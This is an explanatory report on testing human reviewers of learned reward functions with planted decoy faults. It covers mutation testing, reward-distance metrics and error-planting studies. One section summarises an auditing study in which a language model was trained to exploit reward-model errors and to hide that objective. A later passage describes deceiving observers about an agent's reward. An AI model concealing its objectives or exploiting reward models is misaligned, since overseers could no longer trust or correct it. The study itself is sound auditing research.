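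Physicists now practise on planted errors as well. *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024), a report from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, explains that a physicist may check several plans before finding a significant problem, and so gets little practice at spotting one. Reviewers of learned rewards are probably worse off, because they may never find out whether the functions they approved were sound. Nealon and colleagues also plan to require physicists to find every planted error in a set of test plans before they start using the team's system. Those who miss any will get more training first.

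### Missing pieces

A later experiment with the same planning system tested what people check before the software makes a plan. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, told participants they would be evaluating the system's usability but did not mention that some of the material contained errors.

Trainee cancer doctors had to compare each patient's prescription with the request entered into the system. Two of the first four missed a request that listed the wrong lymph nodes for treatment. They complained that the form packed too much into one list, so the researchers separated the left side of the body from the right. Five new trainees then found every error. The groups were too small to be sure that the new layout was responsible, but organisers of a reward review could easily make a similar change.

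Medical physicists had more trouble finding errors in the outline of the region to be treated. The software draws this outline on successive slices of a CT scan. For one patient, the researchers deleted the outline from ten slices, leaving a gap visible to anyone scrolling through the scan. For another, they deleted one side of the outline from every slice. The first physicist found one of the two errors. The researchers then discovered a bug that had stopped the system from reporting the deletions. They fixed it, dropped the one-sided outline from the test and started again. No physicist in the new round noticed that the outline was missing from ten slices.

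Only four physicists took part, and they had good reasons for what they missed. They were busy uploading files and matching organ names, and many saw approval as a formality. Several said that outlining wasn't part of their job and that they weren't comfortable questioning the software or the doctors. They also had to read the outlines in a long PDF instead of their usual planning software. The experiment can't distinguish between an absence being hard to notice and hardly anyone looking for it.

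The trainees who failed to notice poor target coverage also provide some evidence that omissions are hard to spot, since the fault was radiation missing from places that needed it. But both results come from small groups, and neither experiment compared an omission with an equally serious fault of another kind.

A more direct reason to expect trouble with reward functions is that a fault can be an omission, which leaves no wrong number to find. If the delivery robot's designers had forgotten to include people as a feature, the reviewer would see a weight of 1 for distance and 2 for rough ground, both correct. The robot would still take route A past the people, because it would cost 10 and route B would cost 14. On a cost map, the places where people gather would have the same colour as any other clear pavement, so only someone who knew where people gather could see the omission. To catch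 this fault, reviewers have to think about which features the reward function should include before they judge the weights.

The physicists' reluctance to question other people's work could affect a reward review too. An engineer may know exactly how a robot will respond to a cost map but feel unqualified to say how close to pedestrians it should drive. The people who manage the pavement may be able to judge that distance but feel unqualified to question the cost map. Unless the organisers make clear who is responsible for which question, each group may assume that the other has checked it.

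### Seeing a fault and acting on it

Reviewers can also notice a fault and approve the item anyway. In the hazard-testing experiment, five radiation therapists checked CT scans that contained three kinds of error. Four found and rejected all the faulty scans. The fifth named every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but then approved all the scans, which Nealon and colleagues attributed to distractions. If the session had recorded only the final verdicts, it would not have shown that this therapist had seen the errors.

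Clinicians using faulty AI advice may also see signs of a fault without acting on them. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) studied this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states, in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. According to HealthDay (2023), they judged two cases without AI to measure their unaided accuracy. For six others they saw a model's prediction, and the researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw an explanation of it.

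A standard model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the explanations had explicitly shown the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

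The experiment measured how far a bad model misled clinicians who were diagnosing patients, not how many of them could have identified the model as faulty if asked. Reviewers in a decoy test are asked, and they don't have a patient to think about as well, so they should do better. But the result counts against assuming that an expert noticed a fault just because the display showed it. Someone who approves a reward function after seeing all its weights may not have considered what each weight implies.

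In another medical experiment, researchers planted the faults in the explanations themselves. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a model recommended insulin doses and listed how much each piece of patient information had contributed. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled these contributions among the pieces of information. Experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible patient, and the researchers then showed them to doctors without mentioning the shuffling. Organisers who make decoys by shuffling weights would need a similar check, since some shuffled functions could be reasonable. But these doctors, too, had to choose a treatment rather than say whether the explanation made sense.

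### A language model with a hidden objective

The planted fault most similar to a faulty reward function was in a language model. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether researchers could discover an objective that their colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how the colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make. A reward model is a learned reward function that scores a chatbot's answers by imitating human judgement. One invented error was giving a high score to any recipe that contained chocolate.

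The colleagues taught the language model that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the colleagues had trained it. After exploring the model freely, each team received one example of the bad behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and one researcher on the fastest team found the crucial evidence in 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

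That access mattered because the training data included documents describing the 52 errors. Once the teams found these documents, they could read the list or ask the model about it. Some teams used tools for examining the model's internal workings, but an ordinary search for text about unintended AI behaviour found the documents equally well. Anthropic cautions that the data may not explain a real fault so conveniently, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. No team investigated a model without a hidden objective, so the exercise could not measure how often teams would report one that didn't exist.

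A learned reward won't come with documents that describe its faults, but reviewers could ask for the recordings it was learned from. The delivery robot's recording fits only a weight above 2 for people, so a reviewer who had it could reject a decoy with a weight of 1 by arithmetic, without knowing how much room people need. If organisers provide the recordings, they should choose decoys that fit them. Otherwise, a high detection rate may reflect the reviewers' arithmetic more than their judgement.

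## Which alterations make a reward function faulty?

An alteration makes a reward function faulty if it leads to worse behaviour in some situation that matters. Many alterations don't, even when the new numbers look strange. If the organisers use one of these as a decoy, reviewers who approve it are right, but the organisers will record a miss. If two of six decoys are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve both and get a detection rate of 67% instead of 100%.

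### Changes that only look like faults

The simplest harmless change is to multiply every weight by the same positive number. With weights of 2, 8 and 4 instead of 1, 4 and 2, the delivery robot's three routes have total penalties of 36, 28 and 32 instead of 18, 14 and 16. Every total doubles, so the robot still takes route B, and the ranking of routes stays the same on every errand.

Another harmless change is much harder to recognise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and added the change in potential to the reward for each step:

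R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Researchers call this potential-based shaping and use it to help agents learn faster.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short derivation of why it is harmless. Take a route through the states s₀, s₁, … up to s_T. After discounting, step t adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the total. The positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next one, so only the two ends remain:

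G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

G is the route's total reward before shaping, and G′ is the total afterwards. All the routes start in the same place, so Φ(s₀) is the same for each. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the other term to zero if the potentials are bounded. The delivery robot's rewards are not discounted and all its routes end at the customer's door, so that term is also the same for every route.

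Suppose route B passes through a park halfway along, and the organisers give the park a potential of 10 and everywhere else 0. The same formula works for costs. The 7 metres into the park now cost 17, and the 7 metres out cost −3, so the total is still 14. The robot would gain nothing by going in and out of the park repeatedly, because each entry adds 10 to the cost and each exit subtracts 10, though a reviewer who saw the negative cost might worry that it would. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop can earn extra reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

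Shaping is harmless only under certain conditions. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only between behaviours with the same starting conditions. Potentials at the end of the task can also change the ranking. Suppose the robot could leave the parcel in a locker instead of taking it to the door. If the locker had a potential of −20 and the door 0, the total penalty for using the locker would fall by 20, and the robot might stop delivering to the door. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) avoids this by requiring a potential of zero in every final state. Developers sometimes forget this requirement, and *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) includes the mistake in its list of real faults.

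Adding the same amount to every step is also harmless in a task that never ends, but not in the delivery example. An extra penalty of 2 per metre would add up to a larger penalty on longer routes. The three totals would rise to 38, 42 and 36, and the robot would switch to route C.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all behaviours identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of every action unchanged. For example, if crossing a kerb jolts the parcel half the time, a penalty of 2 per crossing is equivalent to a penalty of 4 per jolt. The last group also includes any change to the reward for something that never happens. A robot in a town without ice will behave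 the same whatever its penalty for crossing ice, though the wrong penalty would matter if the operators moved it somewhere with ice.

Any other alteration changes the order of some behaviours, but it may not change which is best. With a weight of 2.25 for people, routes A, B and C have total penalties of 14.5, 14 and 16. Routes A and C have swapped ranks, but the robot still takes B. The altered weight does harm only on the errand with the clear 20-metre route. The organisers should therefore be able to name, for each decoy, a situation in which it leads to worse behaviour.

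Test designers should check supposedly harmless changes by calculation where they can. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

### Lessons from mutation testing

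Software engineers have a similar problem in mutation testing, where they plant small faults in a program and count how many its tests catch. Some of the altered programs, or mutants, behave exactly like the original. No test can catch these equivalent mutants, so counting them as misses makes the tests look worse than they are.

Thomas and colleagues built a tool called μPRL that plants faults in reinforcement-learning systems and tries to filter out mutants equivalent to the original system. For each setting of a fault, they trained ten agents with the fault and ten without, in pairs that faced the same sequence of starting conditions. They then ran each pair again under those conditions and compared the numbers of successes and failures. If fewer than half the pairs differed significantly, they treated the mutant as "likely equivalent". They also excluded trivial mutants, which failed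 in more than 90% of the conditions where the normal agent succeeded.

A mutant judged "likely equivalent" might still fail under untested conditions. If the reward function is small, organisers can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the best behaviour before and after the change.

To make their faults realistic, Thomas and colleagues collected 2,787 discussions and code changes from GitHub and Stack Exchange. They sorted the bugs they found into 48 types and derived 15 mutation operators, or rules for planting a fault. The tool implements eight of them. Two people labelled each item, and their agreement was initially only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but rose to 0.93 after they discussed their disagreements.

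RLMutation, an earlier tool described in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023), combines existing operators based on real faults with others drawn from published lists of bugs. Some operators add noise to the reward, repeat the previous observation or put the rewards in the wrong order. Others remove the end of an episode or change the neural network that chooses actions.

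Few of these operators would produce a useful decoy, because most of them impair how an agent learns without changing what it should pursue. Random noise that averages zero leaves the expected reward of every action unchanged, so adding it is an equivalent change. μPRL includes an operator that changes the scale of the rewards because bad scaling can ruin training, but a reviewer checking the content of the reward function should approve that change.

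The list of real bugs includes badly weighted reward functions and functions that don't cover everything an agent might do, but none of the 15 operators reproduces either fault. Of the three that concern rewards, one changes the discount, one makes rewards rarer and one changes their scale. μPRL implements only the first, because the other two need custom code for each task. Faulty weights would be even harder to plant automatically, since what counts as a bad weight depends on the task. Thomas and colleagues left out papers on inverse reinforcement learning when they chose which software to study, so their list may not represent the faults of learned rewards.

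A comparison of mutants from μPRL and RLMutation shows the value of realistic faults. On one version of the Lunar Lander simulation, a weak set of tests caught 8% of μPRL's mutants and a strong set caught 73%. Both sets caught 83% of RLMutation's mutants, so those mutants couldn't be used to tell good tests from bad ones. Similarly, decoys that every reviewer catches couldn't be used to tell good reviewers from bad ones.

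### Six kinds of fault

Organisers of a decoy test will probably have to design their own faults. The six below are proposals, and no published experiment appears to have tried the whole set on expert reviewers. Some copy documented failures of reward learning, while others are guesses about what could go wrong. The table gives the cost of each route for the delivery robot, which takes the cheapest one:

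| Alteration | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Reversed sign for people | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Weight for people cut from 4 to 1 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Rough ground left out | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Shopfronts used instead of people | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Weights for people and rough ground swapped | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| Costly region moved off route A | 10 | 14 | 16 |

The organisers can reverse the sign of one weight or all of them. If they reversed them all, the robot would gain reward for every metre travelled and never arrive. Chang and colleagues found this fault in the intensive-care model that gave more reward for deeper coma. An engineer could also cause it by confusing costs with rewards. A reviewer only needs to know whether more of something is good or bad, so this should be among the easier faults to catch in a list of weights. On a cost map, the reviewer also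 has to know which colour means high cost. Reversing the signs can barely change the numbers. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function multiplied by a very small number is almost identical to its negative, yet the two rank behaviours in opposite orders.

A wrong trade-off takes more knowledge to spot. The organisers change only one weight, which imitates the ambiguity that arises when weights of 2.25 and 4 for people both fit the operator's choice. Designers also get trade-offs wrong when they set weights by hand. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot whose designer has to balance speed against vibration and energy use. For the delivery robot, a weight of 4 for people means that it will go up to 4 metres out of its way to avoid 1 metre near them. To judge that weight, a reviewer needs to know how long a detour is reasonable, not just that people matter more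 than rough ground. Thinking in detours also helps reviewers avoid flagging weights that have only been rescaled, since doubling them all leaves the acceptable detour unchanged.

A missing feature simulates a designer's oversight, as in the motorway-merging rule that ignored the gap to the car behind. The organisers can either delete the feature or list it with a weight of zero. Both produce the same behaviour, but reviewers should notice a zero weight more easily than a missing feature.

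A spurious feature merely tends to occur alongside the right one. Suppose people always stood outside shops during the recorded drives. A reward function that penalised shopfronts instead of people would fit those drives perfectly. The table shows a day when the people on route A are waiting at a bus stop with no shops nearby, so the robot drives past them.

Michaud and colleagues describe a similar risk for a car that learns to reward braking when the brake indicator on the dashboard is lit. They also found a real case in the video game Seaquest by blurring different parts of the screen and recording how much the predicted reward changed. The learned reward function relied on the score display instead of the action. In another game, Breakout, the display updated one step too late to be useful, and the function relied mainly on the position of the ball. To catch a spurious feature, a reviewer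 has to think of a situation in which it and the right feature would lead to different rewards. The organisers also need such a situation to show that the decoy is faulty.

Swapping two weights could imitate a program that reads columns of data in the wrong order. This is a guess, though RLMutation has a loosely related operator that puts rewards in the wrong order. In the delivery example, the swap only produces a tie between routes A and B. On the errand with the clear 20-metre route, the short route past people now has a penalty of 18, so the robot takes it. Each weight looks plausible by itself, so a reviewer has to know which should be larger. If the correct weights were nearly equal, swapping them would do little harm.

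On a cost map, the organisers can also shift or blur a region. A shift could imitate an error in the robot's estimate of its position, and a blur could imitate a map that is too coarse, although these too are guesses. A shift puts the right costs in the wrong places, while a blur spreads them over a wider area. If the extra cost of 4 per metre near people were spread evenly over a strip three times as wide, it would fall to about 1.3 per metre. Route A's total would then be about 12.7, which is less than route B's. Reviewers can catch either fault only if they know the area or can compare the map with a picture of it. The display may also matter, as it seemed to with the misplaced radiation beams.

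### Three sources of decoys

Editing the learned reward is the easiest way to make a decoy, and the organisers know exactly what is wrong with the result. But edits can leave traces, which a later section discusses, and an edited reward may not resemble one produced by a real learning failure.

Suppose the delivery robot's designers had forgotten to include people as a feature before learning the weights. The operator chose the 14-metre route B over the 10-metre route A, and neither has any rough ground, so B could score higher than A only if the function rewarded distance. A learning algorithm would have to infer that the operator liked long routes, or else treat the choice as a mistake. Relearning the weights without the people feature could therefore produce a robot that takes pointless detours, whereas deleting that feature from the finished function leaves the other weights correct.

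Relearning from corrupted or relabelled recordings can produce more realistic decoys, but with less control over the fault, and sometimes it may produce no fault. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, studied how to hide a reward function from someone who watches the agent. An older method for doing this made the agent behave as randomly as possible while still earning a set minimum reward. Chirra and colleagues prove that an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action, and uses a common learning method, still recovers a reward with the original ranking. Organisers who added this kind of randomness to their recordings could therefore end up with a decoy equivalent to the original.

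Their own algorithm misleads the observer instead. It gives the agent an "anti-reward" for taking poor routes, so the observer concludes that those routes are valuable. They report that it hid the reward function better than earlier methods on several test problems. They designed it for privacy, but organisers could use the same idea to generate misleading recordings and learn a decoy reward function from them.

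Organisers could also relearn the reward from the same recordings under a wrong assumption about the person who made them. Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms assume people are neutral about risk, although they often aren't. A cautious operator might avoid a busy street because of a small chance of collision, and an algorithm that didn't account for caution could infer the wrong reason. This would imitate a common weakness of reward learning, but the organisers would have to check that the resulting function was faulty.

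The remaining option is to use a reward function learned from another expert or another task. Such a function needs no editing, and all its weights come from a real learning process. The four off-road cost maps in the first section, which reflected different driving behaviours, could be used this way. But another expert's reward function may be a reasonable alternative rather than a faulty one. If a cautious driver's map appears among maps for a faster driver, a reviewer who approves it may prefer caution. A function from another task is more clearly wrong, though perhaps also easier to recognise as a decoy.

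Failed designs, such as those in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, are a useful variant because they contain mistakes that people really made. The organisers still need a fixed standard for what counts as faulty, because the worse function in one pair can outperform the better function in another. In that experiment, the worse function in one pair produced agents that averaged 31 steps without hunger, while agents trained with the better function in another pair averaged 30.

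### When the learned reward is already wrong

These tests assume that altering the learned reward makes it worse. If the learned reward is wrong, an alteration could improve it. For example, reversing the sign of the coma weight in the intensive-care model would have corrected an error.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned a weight of 2.25 for people, when the right weight is 4. The organisers don't know this, so they double the weight to 4.5, call the result a decoy and count the original as sound. With a weight of 4.5, the robot keeps away from people on both errands, as it should. An excellent reviewer would approve the decoy and object to the original, so the organisers would record a detection rate of 0% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

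Thomas and colleagues had a similar problem when a planted fault produced a better agent than the original. They excluded those pairs, which they could identify by counting each agent's failures. The organisers of a reward review usually don't have failure counts.

One remedy is to start from a fault that experts agree on beforehand. A separate panel might agree, for example, that the robot must never drive past people to save 4 metres. Any reward function that sends the robot down route A is then faulty, whether or not the learned reward was right. The panel should not also serve as reviewers, because they would know what to look for. This remedy limits the test to faults that experts already recognise, so it can't include any that the whole panel would overlook, as all six physicists overlooked the wrong CT scan.

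The organisers can instead build a base reward that is correct by definition. They invent a task, state its objective in full and calculate whether each altered function leads to worse behaviour. Hungry-Thirsty works this way. The organisers then know which items are faulty and which are sound, but experts may have little use for their own knowledge in an invented task. For example, if the instructions specify the longest acceptable detour around people, a reviewer can check the weights against that limit without knowing anything about pavements.

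A session could combine the two remedies, using some decoys that break a rule the panel agreed on and others from an invented task. The organisers should report the detection rate for each kind separately, since spotting the first kind depends more on knowledge of the domain and spotting the second more on understanding how rewards work.

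## How large should the alteration be?

An alteration should do real harm, but it should be hard enough to notice that some competent reviewers miss it. The organisers can't judge either by how far the numbers have moved. The table shows four possible changes to the delivery robot's weights. Regret is the extra cost, by the correct weights, of the route the robot takes instead of route B:

| Alteration | Change in the weight | Route taken | Regret |
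|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for people cut from 4 to 3 | 1 | B | 0 |
| Weight for rough ground cut from 2 to 1 | 1 | C | 2 |
| Weight for people cut from 4 to 1.5 | 2.5 | A | 4 |
| Weight for people raised from 4 to 40 | 36 | B | 0 |

Cutting the weight for people by 1 does not change the robot's route, and neither does raising it tenfold. Cutting the other weight by 1 sends the robot over rough ground.

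Regret on a single errand changes in jumps. As the organisers gradually lower the weight for people, regret stays at 0 until the weight falls below 2, then jumps to 4 and stays there even when the weight reaches 0. To see harm grow gradually, they have to average regret over many errands.

Suppose that on each errand the robot can avoid travelling one metre near people by taking a detour, which is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 8 metres. With the correct weight of 4, the robot accepts detours of up to 4 metres. With a weight of 3, it wrongly refuses detours of between 3 and 4 metres. These come up on one errand in eight and have an average regret of 0.5, so the average regret over all errands is about 0.06. With a weight of 2, the robot chooses wrongly on one errand in four, with an average regret of 1, so the average over all errands is 0.25. Doubling the cut in the weight quadruples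 the average regret, because a small cut changes the robot's choice only on errands where the two routes were almost equally good.

### Comparing reward functions directly

To calculate regret, the organisers need to know the best behaviour under the altered function. In a large problem they would have to train an agent to find it, which is slow, and a bad result might be due to the training. Regret also covers only the situations they test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers place A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and has no regret. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

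Their alternative is to measure the distance between two reward functions without training anything. The measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and works like this:

1. Choose a sample of steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. Remove any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E averages over the draws.
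3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over the sample. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

Functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance 0, and exact opposites are at distance 1.

The calculation is simple for a cost map if the cost of each move depends only on the ground the robot enters. Step 2 then only subtracts the average cost, so EPIC depends on how closely the costs on the two maps are correlated. If the sample contains every metre of the three routes once, cutting the weight for people to 3 gives a distance of 0.07, cutting the weight for rough ground to 1 gives 0.13, and cutting the weight for people to 1.5 gives 0.25. The regrets are 0, 2 and 4, so they rise in the same order. But raising the weight for people to 40 also gives 0.25, although it causes no regret on this errand. That distance is still justified, because a robot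 with a weight of 40 would go up to 40 metres out of its way to avoid one metre near people, and would do worse on other errands as a result.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from behaving optimally for the decoy shrinks to zero as its distance from the original reward does, provided the sample covers the steps that agents would take. This bound is too loose for the organisers to judge how harmful a decoy is. If every reward is 1 or −1 and the discount is 0.95, regret can never exceed 40, yet the bound reaches 40 at a distance of only 0.125. A large distance does not guarantee harm either. No distance measure could do so in every environment, because all behaviour scores the same where actions make no difference.

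The measured distance depends heavily on the choice of sample. If the organisers sampled only routes B and C, neither of which passes people, every change to the weight for people would have a distance of 0. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this weakness. It was correct throughout a maze except around one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gave more reward than at the goal. In a sample of random movements, its distance from the correct function was only 0.017, while a learned reward that produced near-expert agents had a distance of 0.036. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the correct function. Mixing an expert's movements into the sample raised Mirage's distance to 0.397, because the mixture visited more of the maze.

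### Possible steps and guarantees in both directions

Because EPIC draws states independently, it also evaluates steps that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. This can be useful if the environment might change. The EPIC distance was 0.27 between two reward functions that led to the same route on firm ground but different routes on slippery ground. Evaluating impossible steps can also cause errors with a learned reward function, because its training data included no such steps and its values for them may be arbitrary.

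Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to sample steps that are possible, or nearly so. Their measure is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). On a cost map like the delivery robot's, the adjustment amounts to subtracting the average cost of the ground the robot could have entered instead. In tests with a simulated robot arm, the EPIC distance from the correct function was slightly smaller for a reward learned from comparisons (0.165) than for one learned from numerical labels (0.182), but the agent trained on the first scored 33 and the agent trained on the second scored 82. DARD put the two rewards in the right order, though its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 gave little indication of how much the agents' scores would differ.

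DARD needs a good model of how the environment responds to actions, and it assumes that these responses won't change after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when nearby steps all earn almost the same reward, because noise can then outweigh the real differences. A finely divided cost map may have this problem, since most cells cost the same as their neighbours. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove any limit on regret.

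Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of measures that does have such a limit. One version starts with a fixed way of behaving, such as moving at random, and works out V(s), the total reward this behaviour can expect from each state. It then replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

which is how much better action a is than carrying on with the fixed behaviour. This removes shaping and also any change that leaves the expected reward of every action the same, whereas EPIC and DARD remove only shaping. The remaining steps are to divide each adjusted function by its overall size and measure the distance between the results. The distance is zero if and only if the two functions rank all behaviours identically.

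Suppose someone uses the altered function to choose between two behaviours and picks the worse one. Their loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour, is guaranteed to be at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance. There is also always some pair of behaviours for which the loss is at least a smaller fixed multiple of that distance. But that pair may consist of behaviours that no competent agent would adopt, like the swapped routes A and C in the previous section, so a large distance doesn't prove that a decoy is harmful on the errands that matter.

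Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The STARC version correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Estimating it requires only samples of what happens after each action, but the estimates can be poor in larger problems. In another simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent functions was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for a reversed function was 1.71, so the ranking was still usable.

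Organisers should calculate regret on a realistic set of errands if they can, and use one of these distances to look for harm on errands they hadn't thought of.

### Hard to see but harmful

The harm an alteration does is separate from how visible it is. The negative cost of leaving the park in the previous section looked alarming but did no harm. A weight of 2.25 for people looks as ordinary as a weight of 4, but it has a regret of 6 on the errand with the clear 20-metre route. On a cost map, a single low-cost cell in a long, high-cost hedge could be almost invisible and still send the robot through the hedge.

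The most informative decoys are harmful and hard to spot. Reviewers can catch an absurd weight without much expertise, but catching a subtle, harmful one takes the judgement that people expect from an expert review. A subtle weight may also be closer to what a learning algorithm would produce, since a weight of 2.25 for people fits the operator's recorded choice and a weight of 0 doesn't.

Small changes often do little harm, so the organisers have to look for something that magnifies them. One option is a reward that an agent can collect repeatedly, like the 1.5 per step it could earn by standing at the water in Hungry-Thirsty. Another is a place that rarely appears in the recordings, like the false goal in Mirage. A third is a close choice that the robot makes every day, where even a tiny change of weight could switch its usual route.

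### Detection against size

Psychologists who study perception plot how often people detect something against how strong it is, such as a tone against its loudness. The resulting curve is called a psychometric function, and it is usually S-shaped. A common formula is

P(x) = g + (1 − g − q)F(x)

where P(x) is the detection rate for an alteration of size x, and F rises from 0 for invisible alterations to 1 for obvious ones. The floor g is the chance rate. The lapse rate q is how often people miss even an obvious fault, through distraction or a slip, so the ceiling is 1 − q.

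Suppose a panel marks 10% of sound reward functions as faulty. It would also mark about 10% of decoys as faulty if the alterations were too small to see. If it misses 5% of the most obvious decoys, its detection rate rises from 10% to 95% as the alterations get larger, with a midpoint of 52.5%. The lowest rate depends on the question reviewers are asked. If they have to say which of two functions is faulty, it is 50%, because they would be right half the time by guessing.

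Nobody appears to have plotted this curve for reviewers of reward functions, and it may not be S-shaped for them. Some reviewers might never think about a particular feature, so they would miss a fault in it at any size. If a third of a panel never considered the feature, the panel's detection rate would level off at around two thirds. The organisers shouldn't attribute those misses to lapses, since more careful reading wouldn't help people who don't know what to look for.

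Organisers learn little from decoys that reviewers almost always or almost never detect. Imagine that a panel detects 40% of medium-sized decoys when shown a list of weights and 80% when shown a cost map, but detects nearly all the blatant decoys and almost none of the tiniest with either display. A test using only blatant and tiny decoys would miss this difference. A harmful decoy that nobody detects does show that the review can't be relied on to catch that fault, but the organisers need only a few of those.

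### A ladder of sizes

To estimate the curve, the organisers can make the same fault in four or five sizes. This ladder uses the errands with detours of up to 8 metres:

| Weight for people | Errands affected | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 in 16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1.00 |

Each cut is twice as large as the previous one and does four times as much harm. A weight of 1, with an average regret of 0.56, would add a fifth level.

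Only the size of the alteration should change within a ladder, not the kind of fault or the display. No reviewer should see two rungs made from the same base function, because a reviewer who saw two lists that differed only in the weight for people, 3 in one and 2 in the other, would know which number to check. Reviewers should also judge some sound functions, to provide a baseline for comparison. If the panel makes 20 independent judgements on each rung, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 percentage points. Four rungs would take 80 judgements for a single kind of fault, so most projects could run only a few ladders.

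The closest published example tested AI reviewers, not people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. There were four kinds of error, each in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might be a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, a clear one might be two swapped digits, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Each altered copy contained one error of each kind, and the AI systems also reviewed clean copies so that the researchers could count false alarms.

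Detection generally rose with severity, but the severity levels didn't suit every reviewer. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, so harder ones would have been needed to find the limit of what they could detect. Two small systems caught under 5% of even the blatant errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that the labels are comparable only within one kind of error, so a subtle citation error may be much harder to catch than a subtle numerical one. The labels also combine how visible an error is with how much harm it does. A subtle "general" error was a typo, while a blatant one was a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Reviewers could catch more of the blatant errors because these are easier to see or because they seem more worth reporting. Grading alterations by calculated regret would at least show how much harm each one does.

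### Choosing the rungs

The organisers probably won't choose the right size of alteration at the first attempt. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that scores reached the ceiling. After several revisions, individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors, a wide enough range to tell good systems from bad ones.

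Litvak made the errors harder to detect partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes, for example by removing the explanation of how a key measure was calculated. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. This may have been the only practical way to make the papers difficult, but it changed the kind of fault as well as its size. The equivalent in a reward review would be to leave people out of the reward function instead of giving them the wrong weight. If detection then fell, the organisers couldn't tell whether reviewers missed the fault because it was smaller or because they were worse at noticing omissions.

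A pilot with only two or three people can identify alterations that are too easy or too hard to catch. The pilot testers shouldn't join the main panel, because they have already seen the decoys. The organisers can add a smaller alteration if everyone catches the smallest one, provided the new one still does harm. If everyone misses the largest, they should first check that the display contains enough information to reveal it.

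Discarding every decoy that a pilot tester catches would go too far. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter in *FLAWS* to build a difficult test for AI reviewers. They had two language models insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims, then discarded errors that the model that had inserted them judged too easy or could find in a fresh session. After this and a check for misquoted text, 39% of one model's errors and 7% of the other's remained. The best system found 39% of the errors in the finished test when it could point to ten passages per paper, and 19% when it could point to three.

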